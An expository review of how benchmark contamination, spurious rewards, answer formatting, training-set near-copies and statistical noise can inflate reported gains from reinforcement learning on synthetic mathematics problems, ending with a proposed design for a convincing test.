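A model may favor the right answer to a competition problem because it has seen the problem before, so sharpening can raise its score through recall instead of better reasoning. A score can also rise because the model starts putting its answers where the grading program reads them, or because researchers designed the training problems to resemble the test.

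### Finishing problems from memory

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models had memorized problems by showing them only the beginning of each one. One MATH-500 problem is to count the whole numbers n greater than 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the problem word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7, while Llama3.1-8B continued with a different question.

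The table gives the share of problems that each model finished exactly when it saw the first 60% of the text. LiveMathBench is a set of 100 problems from May 2025, after these models came out:

| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 42.2% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 33.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B Base | 32.0% | 41.0% | 23.3% | 0% | 0% |
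| Qwen3-14B Base | 43.6% | 48.2% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama's 3.8% is probably due to some problems having predictable endings. But guessing can't explain why Qwen3-14B completed the text of ten of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and none from 2025.

The Qwen models could also answer some problems when given only part of the text. Over 16 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 18.3% with the full text and 14.2% with only the first 40%. On AIME 2025, the same truncation lowered its average from 6.9% to zero. So about three quarters of its AIME 2024 score may come from memorized problems, though it might have solved some of those without having memorized them.

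Instruction-tuned models recalled much less. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 11.7% when given the full AIME 2024 problems and 0.2% when given only the first 40% of each problem. This may partly be because such a model treats an incomplete problem as a faulty question instead of continuing it. Motwani and colleagues also used an Instruct model, so these results don't establish that contamination caused its larger gain on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025.

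*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that benchmark test sets have also entered the training data of recent base models.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but deliberately gave it bad rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose anyway:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
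| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing (the program chose at random) | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the right format | 13.8 points |

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, and that Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

*Spurious Rewards* traces the effect of random rewards to the cap that GRPO puts on each update, which keeps the rewards from averaging out. Wu and colleagues give an example with a cap of 20%. For a token with a probability of 50%, the cap takes effect below 40% and above 60%, and it pulls the token back equally from both sides. For a token with a probability of 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which is impossible, so only the upward pull from the lower limit remains and the token tends to become more likely. Random rewards therefore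 strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write.

One disputed explanation for the gains, from Shao and colleagues, is Qwen's tendency to write a Python program as part of its solution, even though nothing runs the program. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of such solutions from about 65% to over 90%, and accuracy rose along with it, according to *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects post by one of Shao's co-authors.

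Wu and colleagues think the training mostly brought out remembered answers, but they also found another cause in the model's official chat template, which marks the text as part of a conversation. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it, a difference of 21.6 points. Training with random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points, about what we would expect if the model had only learned to cope with the template. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team similarly found that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's score by 19.4% over the default prompt without any training.

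Later papers haven't settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether the bias from the cap is strong enough to act as a learning signal. It also argues that its training problems, from the DeepScaleR collection, were not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. This is a weak defence against contamination, because the model could still have memorised the test problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle. Llama almost never wrote code for these puzzles, so the habit of writing code can't be the whole explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favours memorisation as the explanation.

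These accounts are compatible, because the cap could strengthen a remembered answer in one problem and a useful habit in another. Under either account, a Qwen2.5 base model that gains 20 points on MATH-500 after practising on generated puzzles may have learned nothing from them. Training it on the same puzzles with random rewards would be a good way to check. Wang and colleagues' gains from logic puzzles passed this check.

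### A generator as a clean test

To separate memory from reasoning, Wu and colleagues needed problems that no model could have seen, so they wrote a generator. RandomCalculation takes whole numbers from 0 to 100, along with fractions, squares and cubes made from them, and joins them with random additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. The difficulty parameter is the number of these operations, from 1 to 20. One five-step problem is

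45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

which comes to about 8586.00037.

A model rarely gets every decimal right, so an all-or-nothing reward would nearly always be zero. For an answer a and a correct value b, Wu and colleagues used

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. In this example, an answer of 8586 earns almost the full reward, and 8500 earns about 0.495.

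Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step ones, keeping 300 of each for testing. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily, and its average score after training was higher than the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable. It produced small gains on five-step problems, which they attributed to learning the format, but these faded on ten-step ones. When they reversed the rewards, so that worse answers earned more, performance collapsed. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also improved only with correct rewards, though it never beat the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version.

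Here the generator produces both the training problems and the test. The model can't have memorised the test, and the researchers could use the step count to choose problems that left the model plenty of room to improve.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains from random rewards. That goes a bit too far, because the two tests differ in more than age. Long decimal arithmetic gives a model less chance to use its other mathematical habits than MATH-500 does, and the arithmetic reward gave partial credit instead of being all-or-nothing. New problems in the style of MATH-500 would have made a fairer comparison. The result for correct rewards is more solid. It shows that a model can improve on problems it has never seen, by more than picking the best of its existing attempts would allow.

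### Answers in the right place

A change in answer format can raise a model's score even on a clean test. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compares base models with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Asked for a runner's average speed, one base model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model puts the letter B in a box, the usual format for mathematics answers. Both answers are right, but a grading program that reads only boxed answers marks the base model's wrong.

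The size of the gain therefore depends on the grading program. These figures all come from the same two models' answers to 500 school science questions:

| Where the program looks for the answer | Gain from training |
|---|---|
| Only in a box | +30.6 points |
| In a box or in an explicit statement (Lyu's program) | +9.8 points |
| In a box first, then for a letter anywhere in the text | +1.0 point |
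| Only on a line that begins with "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

Lyu tested four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with other researchers' published scoring programs, but 82% of that gain disappeared with Lyu's program. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the effect was close to zero for programs that read boxed answers, because the base models already boxed nearly all their answers. It was also close to zero for a 32-billion-parameter pair.

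Format is therefore a more likely explanation when researchers train a small model on mathematics or puzzles and then report a gain on multiple-choice science questions. It matters less on AIME if the base model already boxes its answers. Low starting scores are a warning sign on any test. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official scores for the same models and found that most of the papers' scores were too low.

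### Shared sources and near copies

Test problems can also reach a model through the training set. In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced 1.45 million problems from 13 public RLVR datasets and the collections behind them. Over 99.7% came from 20 original sources. The two largest, a set of Chinese school exercises and a set of olympiad problems, supplied 44% of the total. About 31% were synthetic or partly synthetic, including 83,407 from a source named after the AMC. Researchers who compare two of these datasets are often comparing selections from the same sources.

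Huang and colleagues found 36,148 problems that were at least 90% similar to a problem in one of 14 benchmarks. Many differed only in spacing or punctuation. One of these was a near copy of a MATH-500 problem and appeared in DeepScaleR, the collection that *Exploration vs Exploitation* had used as clean training data.

In one match between a training problem and a benchmark problem, a player fills a row of nine cells with powers of 2 and merges equal ones until only 2ⁿ is left. The training problem asks for the greatest possible number of moves in terms of n. The benchmark version sets n to 40 and adds a genie who has no effect on the answer, so a model that remembers the formula only has to substitute 40.

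These copies don't seem to have inflated AIME scores much. Huang and colleagues removed them from two datasets and trained two Qwen3 base models on the original and cleaned versions of each. The average score over seven tests was slightly higher with the cleaned data in all four comparisons. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 23.4% on AIME 2024 after training on the cleaned DeepScaleR dataset, up from 16.9% with the original. MATH-500 scores fell by 0.6 to 1.7 points in three of the four comparisons, so the copies may have helped a little on that test. However, cleaning the training set can't remove anything the base model has already memorized.

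Synthetic problems need to be checked for benchmark contamination as much as collected ones, because the model that writes them may have been trained on the benchmark questions. The usual filters look for long strings of words shared with those questions, so they miss reworded problems. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues for this reason that removing exact copies doesn't remove contamination. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compared training samples with 30 benchmarks by similarity, had a language model judge the closest matches, and removed 20,671 samples. These were only 0.09% of the data, but they matched 6% of the benchmark questions.

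A training set can also resemble a test without containing any of it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three problems like those in GSM8K with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second may just be completing a familiar pattern. Synthetic data is often designed to resemble a test, as when Bao and colleagues trained on thousands of variants of AIME problems. The gain on AIME is real, but it may not extend to mathematics in other styles.

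### Problems built from the test's own errors

*Logics-STEM* goes a step further and uses a model's mistakes on benchmarks to decide what it should practise. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Logics-STEM*, first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about two million solutions from a larger model. They then followed these steps:

1. The model takes benchmarks such as AIME 2025 and MATH-500, and the researchers collect the questions it gets wrong.
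2. For each of these, a search program finds the 30 most closely related documents in a library of papers and textbooks.
3. DeepSeek-R1 writes two problems from each document and answers them, then answers them again without seeing its first answers. If the two disagree, a majority vote over further attempts decides.
4. The model trains on the result, about 30,000 problems in all.

Each failed question can therefore lead to as many as 60 new problems on related material. To see which failures were most useful, Xu and colleagues made one set from mistakes on mathematics tests (MATH-500, AIME 2024 and 2025, and HMMT) and another from mistakes on science questions such as those in GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. They trained the model on each set with GRPO:

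| Source of the failures | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro (science) | CMMLU (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 90.2% | 85.6% | 69.0% | 73.2% | 85.4% | 86.8% |
| Mathematics tests | 89.8% | 86.0% | 70.4% | 72.7% | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| Science questions | 90.4% | 87.1% | 74.8% | 73.9% | 85.6% | 88.3% |

The science set did better on all six tests, including the three mathematics contests that had supplied failures for the other set. Xu and colleagues suggest that science questions involve more complex reasoning, which carries over better to other subjects. Another possible explanation is that the science documents were more varied.

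A benchmark used to choose the training data is no longer an independent test. In the mathematics run, the failures came from AIME and HMMT, which were also used to measure the improvement. Even a large gain would therefore have been hard to interpret, and the gain was small. The science run's 5.8-point gain on HMMT is better evidence because its failures came from other tests. That figure may still be too high, since what seems to be the same starting model is listed at 71.5% on HMMT in another table in the paper, which would reduce the gain to 3.3 points. Liang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by taking failures from their training problems.

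### New contests, other models and altered problems

The simplest safeguard is to test on a contest held after the model's release. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds the February 2025 HMMT to its tests because of evidence that AIME 2024 had leaked. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) checks a method for training without answer keys by testing Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2026 and the 2025 and 2026 HMMT, all held after the model's release.

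A contest held after the base model's release can still leak into training if another model writes the training problems or solutions. For example, a Qwen2.5 model from 2024 trained on the output of a teacher released in 2026 may pick up contest problems from the teacher's training data. To rule this out, the contest has to be newer than every model and dataset involved. Each new contest has few problems, and one year's exam may be harder than another's, so a smaller gain on the newer exam doesn't prove that the older one leaked.

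Testing several families of models would have exposed the random-reward effect at once, since Llama and OLMo2 barely benefited. But a gain that appears in Qwen and not in Llama may still be real, because Llama may just lack the mathematical ability to benefit. On RandomCalculation, where memorization played no part, Qwen still gained more from correct rewards than Llama did.

Altered problems test whether a model can do more than repeat a stored answer. Some researchers have replaced GSM8K's fixed questions with many versions that have different names and numbers. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues moved programming contest problems into everyday settings. But a model that remembers the formula can still solve a problem after its numbers change, as the game with nine cells shows. A more thorough change can make the problem harder or easier, and then a different score is only weak evidence of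 memorization.

### Tests that models write for each other

A test that keeps producing new problems would avoid some of these limits. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Each of 19 leading models wrote 30 problems and tried to solve the other models' problems. A model's rating, based on the Rasch formula, depended equally on solving problems and on writing hard ones.

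Each model wrote its own prompt, used it to produce a problem and then made the problem harder. In a test with four strong models as authors, solvers got 5.1% of the problems wrong when the authors wrote them in one step, 9.5% when they wrote a prompt first, and 25.0% when they also made the problems harder afterwards. These models were much stronger than most of those in the training studies, so asking a model for something harder can still produce problems that challenge the best solvers. It doesn't do so reliably, as 39% of the valid problems in the main run were solved by every solver.

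The benchmark also got harder as better models were added. At least one of the three best earlier solvers failed to solve 27.6% of the problems written by the two newest models, compared with 8.0% of the problems written by the other models.

The grading also relies on the models. When any solver's answer differed from the author's, GPT-5.4, which was also the highest-rated solver, judged whether the problem was sound and which answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, another solver, agreed with GPT-5.4 on whether to keep a problem 97.5% of the time. This supports the choice of judge, but both models could make the same mistakes.

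*MathDuels* is better suited to ranking models than to measuring the effect of training. Its ratings depend on which other models take part, so a comparison before and after training would need a fixed set of opponents and problems. A student model that has practised on thousands of problems written by GPT or Gemini models may also have an advantage on new problems written by the same models, because the style is familiar. RandomCalculation doesn't have this weakness, because no language model writes its problems, but it tests only arithmetic.

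## How large a gain must be to count

Even on a test that no model has seen before, a score based on 30 problems is imprecise. Suppose a model makes k attempts at each of n problems, and p is its solve rate on a given problem. If the problems are a random sample of those the organisers could have set, the variance of the average score is

(1/n) × [variance of p between problems + average of p(1 − p) / k]

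In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends treating every benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger pool, because researchers usually care about a skill rather than one particular list of questions. The standard error is the square root of the measured score's variance, and the true score usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured score.

If a model averages 20% on a set of 30 AIME problems, and the solve rates of different problems have a standard deviation of 0.25, then the variance between problems is 0.25² = 0.0625. The average of p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate on a problem, is 0.2 − 0.2² − 0.0625 = 0.0975. The standard error is 7.3 percentage points with one attempt at each problem, 4.8 with 16 attempts, and 4.6 with 64. Further attempts would leave it at about 4.6, so reducing it would require more problems.

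### Comparing models on the same problems

The difference between two such scores varies more by chance than either score alone, because both are uncertain. With unlimited attempts, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 4.6 = 6.5 points, so a gain would have to reach almost 13 points, or nearly four problems, to be distinguishable from chance.

A paired comparison does better. It subtracts one model's solve rate from the other's on each problem and looks at how much those differences vary. A hard exam pulls both models down, and the subtraction removes most of that shared effect. If d is the difference in solve rate on one problem, the variance of the average difference is

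(1/n) × [variance of d + (average of p(1 − p) for model A + the same for model B) / k]

Suppose both models resemble the one in the example and their solve rates have a correlation of 0.9. The variance of d is then 2 × 0.0625 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.0125. For 30 problems, the standard errors of the difference are:

| Attempts per problem | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 points | 8.3 points |
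| 4 | 7.6 points | 4.5 points |
| 16 | 6.8 points | 2.9 points |
| 64 | 6.5 points | 2.3 points |
| Unlimited | 6.5 points | 2.0 points |

Extra attempts help much more when the comparison is paired, because most of the remaining noise then comes from the attempts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same in real results from many pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison typically needs a difference of 11 points to be convincing. Pairing and averaging over attempts reduce this to between 2 and 4 points.

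A paired comparison requires both models to attempt the same problems, with a count of each model's successes on each problem. Most papers publish only the averages, so readers can't redo the comparison. Pairing helps only to the extent that the same problems are hard for both models, which is likely when both come from the same base model.

Under Miller's formula for planning a test, the true gain must be about 2.8 standard errors for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 16 attempts in the example, that is 8 points on 30 problems. Detecting a 3-point gain would take about 215 problems, or about seven years of AIME problems.

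### Attempts, test problems and training runs

The results of a training study depend on chance in three ways. The model's answers vary between attempts, the exam could have contained different problems, and training with a different random seed would have produced a different model. Many papers report only the variation between attempts, or none.

Scores vary widely between runs of the same model. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. For AIME, the upper figure is presumably a range rather than a standard deviation, because independent single attempts at 30 problems can't give a standard deviation above 9.1 points. In their later tests, most standard deviations on AIME were between 3 and 7 points, or one to two problems. They recommend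 averaging at least ten runs.

They then retested published models under common settings, with ten runs for AIME and three for MATH-500. The studies behind these models weren't about synthetic problems in particular, but they used similar algorithms, base models and exams:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
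| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting model) | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% | 76.5% |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (starting model) | 3.3% | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7% | 15.7% | 83.9% |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported strong gains, but these disappeared. DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero held up on both exams.

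STILL-3 is a less clear case. Hochlehnert and colleagues count it among the models without a significant improvement. But its lead of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors if attempts are the only source of noise, so it probably is better on those 30 problems. On the next year's 30 the lead is 1.7 points. LIMR is more extreme, with a gain of ten points on one exam and a small loss on the other. Averaging more attempts at the 2024 problems would only have made the ten points look more certain. (Contamination of the 2024 exam is a likely reason, given what Qwen2.5-Math-7B can recite of it.)

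Few studies repeat the training itself. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports two runs of one recipe that differed by up to 2.1 points on most benchmarks and by 4.0 on GPQA. *DyJR* (2026) compares four reinforcement learning methods with three runs of each. On Beyond AIME, a competition-style test, the methods averaged between 10.7% and 12.7%, while the standard deviation between runs of the same method ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 points. On a task outside mathematics, *Why2Speak* (2026) found more variation between runs than between the two rewards it compared, and with one of the rewards the effect changed sign.

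### Reported gains, counted in problems

Converting percentages into problems makes the size of a gain easier to judge:

| Comparison | Test | Gain | In problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAND-Math, after hardening against before | AIME 2025 | 2.85 points | 0.9 of 30 |
| Question-begets-Question, ordered against shuffled | AIME 2025 and 2026 | 2.02 points | 1.2 of 60 |
| *h1*, trained on chains against untrained | AIME 2024 | 5.42 points | 1.6 of 30 |
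| *h1*, trained on chains against untrained | AIME 2025 | 1.25 points | 0.4 of 30 |
| *FLAMES*, complexity against practice methods | OlympiadBench | 2.1 points | 14 of 675 |

Manem and colleagues made 16 attempts at each problem and give no error bars for SAND-Math, but the retests allow a rough estimate. In the retests, a model that averaged 52% on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 6.3 points between single runs. Averaging 16 runs would reduce that to 1.6 points, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of 2.2 points. The gain from hardening is only 1.3 times that standard error, which doesn't include variation from the choice of problems or the training run.

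Bao and colleagues give error bars of ±0.45 points for the ordered run and ±0.61 for the shuffled one, but these leave out the variation between training runs. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of one point, that variation alone would give the difference between two single runs a standard error of 1.4 points, so a gap of two points isn't conclusive.

The *h1* scores come from 32 attempts at each problem, or 960 per exam. On AIME 2024, the number of correct attempts rose from 49 to 101. Random variation between attempts can't explain that increase, so the trained model is better on this exam. But with 32 attempts per problem, almost the whole gain could come from two problems that the model learned to solve reliably. On AIME 2025, the number rose from 17 to 29, which is suggestive at best.

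OlympiadBench is large enough for smaller differences to matter, but each *FLAMES* score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Comparing models problem by problem might not help much when each model gives only one answer per problem. If two models disagreed about whether they solved 20% of the problems, the paired standard error of their difference would also be 1.7 points. Both complexity methods beat all four practice methods, which is some evidence of a real advantage, but these comparisons are not independent because all six methods were tested on the same 675 problems.

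Seegmiller and colleagues compared ten existing methods, which makes 45 pairs. If none of the methods differed, about two pairs would look significant at the usual 5% level. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions and argues that claims about rankings need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

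### Whether gains carry over depends on the scale

Motwani and colleagues found gains of similar size on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The similarity disappears on other scales:

| Scale | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before and after | 64.2% → 69.2% | 5.1% → 10.5% | 1.8% → 3.0% |
| Percentage points | +5.0 | +5.4 | +1.3 |
| Ratio of scores | 1.08 | 2.06 | 1.71 |
| Rise in log-odds | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
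| Reduction in wrong answers | 14% | 6% | 1% |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones. The chains helped most with competition problems when gains are measured by ratio or log-odds, but most with the easier test when gains are measured by the share of mistakes removed. The paper's headline figure of 2.06 is a ratio, which makes a gain from a low starting score look larger.

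Log-odds seem the natural choice for comparing gains on individual problems, because in the Rasch model a rise in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of every problem. The log-odds of an average over problems of mixed difficulty can rise by much less. Suppose a model solves each problem in the easy half of a test 95% of the time and each problem in the hard half 5% of the time, for an average of 50%. If its ability rises enough to add 1 to the log-odds of every problem, the solve rates become about 98% and 12%. The average is then 55%, and its log-odds have risen by only 0.2. MATH-500 has a wide range of difficulty, so its smaller rise doesn't prove that the model gained less there. Fitting one ability scale to the results on individual problems would be a better check.

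Scores are close to the ceiling on the easy half of this test and close to the floor on the hard half, so a rise in ability barely changes them. Retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues show the floor effect. The smallest Qwen2.5 base model in their tests scored 3.3% on MATH-500, and its instruction-tuned version scored 57.5%. On AIME 2024, the two scored 0.0% and 1.3%. "No transfer to competition problems" can therefore mean that a small model has improved a lot but not yet enough to raise its competition score noticeably.

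### Consistency near the ceiling

For the strongest models, the ceiling is the bigger problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) separates such models by testing whether they are right every time. It has 136 families of four closely related questions that most people find easy, and each model answers every question six times. The paper reports both pass@4 and pass^4, the chance that four attempts are all correct. If c of the six answers are right, pass^4 is the number of ways to choose four of the c right answers divided by the number of ways to choose any four of the six. With five right answers out of six, pass@1 is 83%, pass@4 is 100% and pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. The result for a family is the product of the values for its four questions.

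The five best models scored 96% to 98% at pass@1 but averaged 85.8% on whole families. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on families.

Much of this widening comes from multiplying the success rates on the four questions in a family. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on those questions were independent, it would score 77.4% on families, and it scored 80.5%. Failing one question therefore hardly predicts failing the others in its family, which suggests that the failures are mostly slips or difficulties with one particular version. Most of the wrong answers across all the models also involved images. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the mathematical and algorithmic families, so even this stricter score leaves little room for improvement there.

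A program that generates problems can easily produce such families of variants, and a study that trains on synthetic problems could use them to check whether a gain survives a change of numbers. The variants don't count as independent problems, though. Miller gives the example of a test of 250 questions, each in ten languages, where accounting for the grouping nearly doubled the standard error. Similarly, testing on 5,000 puzzles from 50 templates may provide little more information about new kinds of puzzle than testing on 50 puzzles.

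### Settings that change the score

The same model can score quite differently depending on how researchers run the test. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured several of these effects:

- **Temperature.** Going from 0 to 1 changed the scores of some models by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens, moved them by up to 8.
- **Hardware.** One model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. Averages of ten runs would spread over about 4 points by chance, so the machines probably account for only part of this.
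- **Testing software.** Two programs agreed on one model at 26.6% but gave another 22.2% and 17.7%. With three runs each, that gap could be chance.
- **Prompt.** Instruction-tuned models did worse without their usual chat template, unlike the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

They recommend finding the best temperature for each model. This is fair only if the search uses problems that aren't in the test, since otherwise it can select a temperature that scored well by luck. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make results more stable. At temperature zero, a model that used to answer a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time will always get it right, and a model that did so 40% of the time will always get it wrong. Variation between attempts then becomes variation between problems, which more attempts can't average out.

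Token limits are a particular problem in training studies because a model under a tight limit can gain by learning to finish in time, which is useful but isn't better mathematics. Bao and colleagues allowed 3,072 tokens per answer, while Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed most models 32,768 and found that short limits lowered scores badly. Reasoning effort also affects the newest models' scores. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the mathematical families in *Humanity's First Exam* fell from 97.5% at high effort to 55.1% at low effort.

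The choice of checkpoint, the saved version of the model that researchers decide to test, can even reverse a result. These are AIME scores from Bao and colleagues' runs:

| Training | Best checkpoint | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Question-begets-Question, ordered | 17.1% | 16.5% |
| Question-begets-Question, shuffled | 14.6% | 14.4% |
| Harder seeds | 14.2% | 11.4% |
| Old AIME problems only | 13.7% | 11.5% |
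| Mixed seeds | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| Static augmentation | 12.4% | 12.1% |

Adding similar synthetic problems to the old ones helped slightly when final models were compared, but hurt when best checkpoints were compared. Bao and colleagues compare final models, which is the right choice because they fixed the number of rounds in advance. A best-checkpoint score is biased upwards because it is the highest of several noisy scores. If ten checkpoints were equally good and each score had a standard error of one point, the highest score would be about 1.5 points too high on average.

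Motwani and colleagues' scores also rose unevenly. Their model started at 5.1% on AIME 2024 and scored 7.2%, 5.7%, 10.0% and 10.5% after training on chains of up to two, three, four and five problems. Had they stopped at three, they would have found almost no improvement. Scores from very early checkpoints are even less reliable. After one pass through the data, the models in *Where and What to Reward?* scored from 7.3% to 73.2% on HumanEval, mostly because some had learned the answer format sooner than others.

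As a simple remedy, Wang suggests averaging the results on each problem over several consecutive checkpoints. In one comparison on 500 software tasks, averaging five checkpoints raised the difference between two training methods from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

The number of attempts allowed also matters. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two trained models with their starting models at different values of k:

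| Model | Test | Gain at pass@1 | Gain at pass@5 | Gain at pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (reinforcement learning) | AIME 2024 | +9.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| DeepScaleR (reinforcement learning) | AIME 2025 | +4.4 | +3.6 | +2.2 |
| S1.1-7B (imitation of DeepSeek-R1) | AIME 2024 | +5.7 | +10.9 | +13.5 |
| S1.1-7B (imitation of DeepSeek-R1) | AIME 2025 | +11.9 | +10.5 | +10.4 |

On the 2024 exam, DeepScaleR mostly became more reliable on problems its starting model could already solve within ten attempts. The model trained to imitate a stronger one kept its lead, as one would expect if it had learned something new. Even these figures are uncertain, because the same paper's main results list DeepScaleR's gain on AIME 2025 as 8.0 points, not 4.4.

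### A minimal convincing test

A test of whether harder synthetic problems help with competition mathematics could be fairly simple:

1. Train the same base model on two sets of problems that differ only in difficulty, with the same solution writer (if there is one) and the same amount of training, counted in tokens as well as updates.
2. Repeat each training at least three times with different random seeds, and decide beforehand which checkpoint to test.
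3. Test on about 200 competition problems newer than every model and dataset involved. AIME 2025 and 2026 supply only 60, so the rest have to come from HMMT and other contests. Add an easier set on which the model starts near the middle of the scale.
4. Make 16 attempts at each problem, with identical settings and a generous token limit, and report how many answers the limit cut off.
5. Publish the number of correct attempts for every problem and every run. Compare the two groups problem by problem, and allow for the variation between runs. Software for paired and grouped comparisons already exists, such as the Python library in *evalci* (2026).

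Under the assumptions above (a correlation of 0.9 between the models and a standard deviation of one point between training runs), the difference would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the test would detect a true gain of 3.4 points 80% of the time. The gains from hardening in SAND-Math and from ordering in Question-begets-Question are still smaller than that, so confirming them would take more problems and more training runs.
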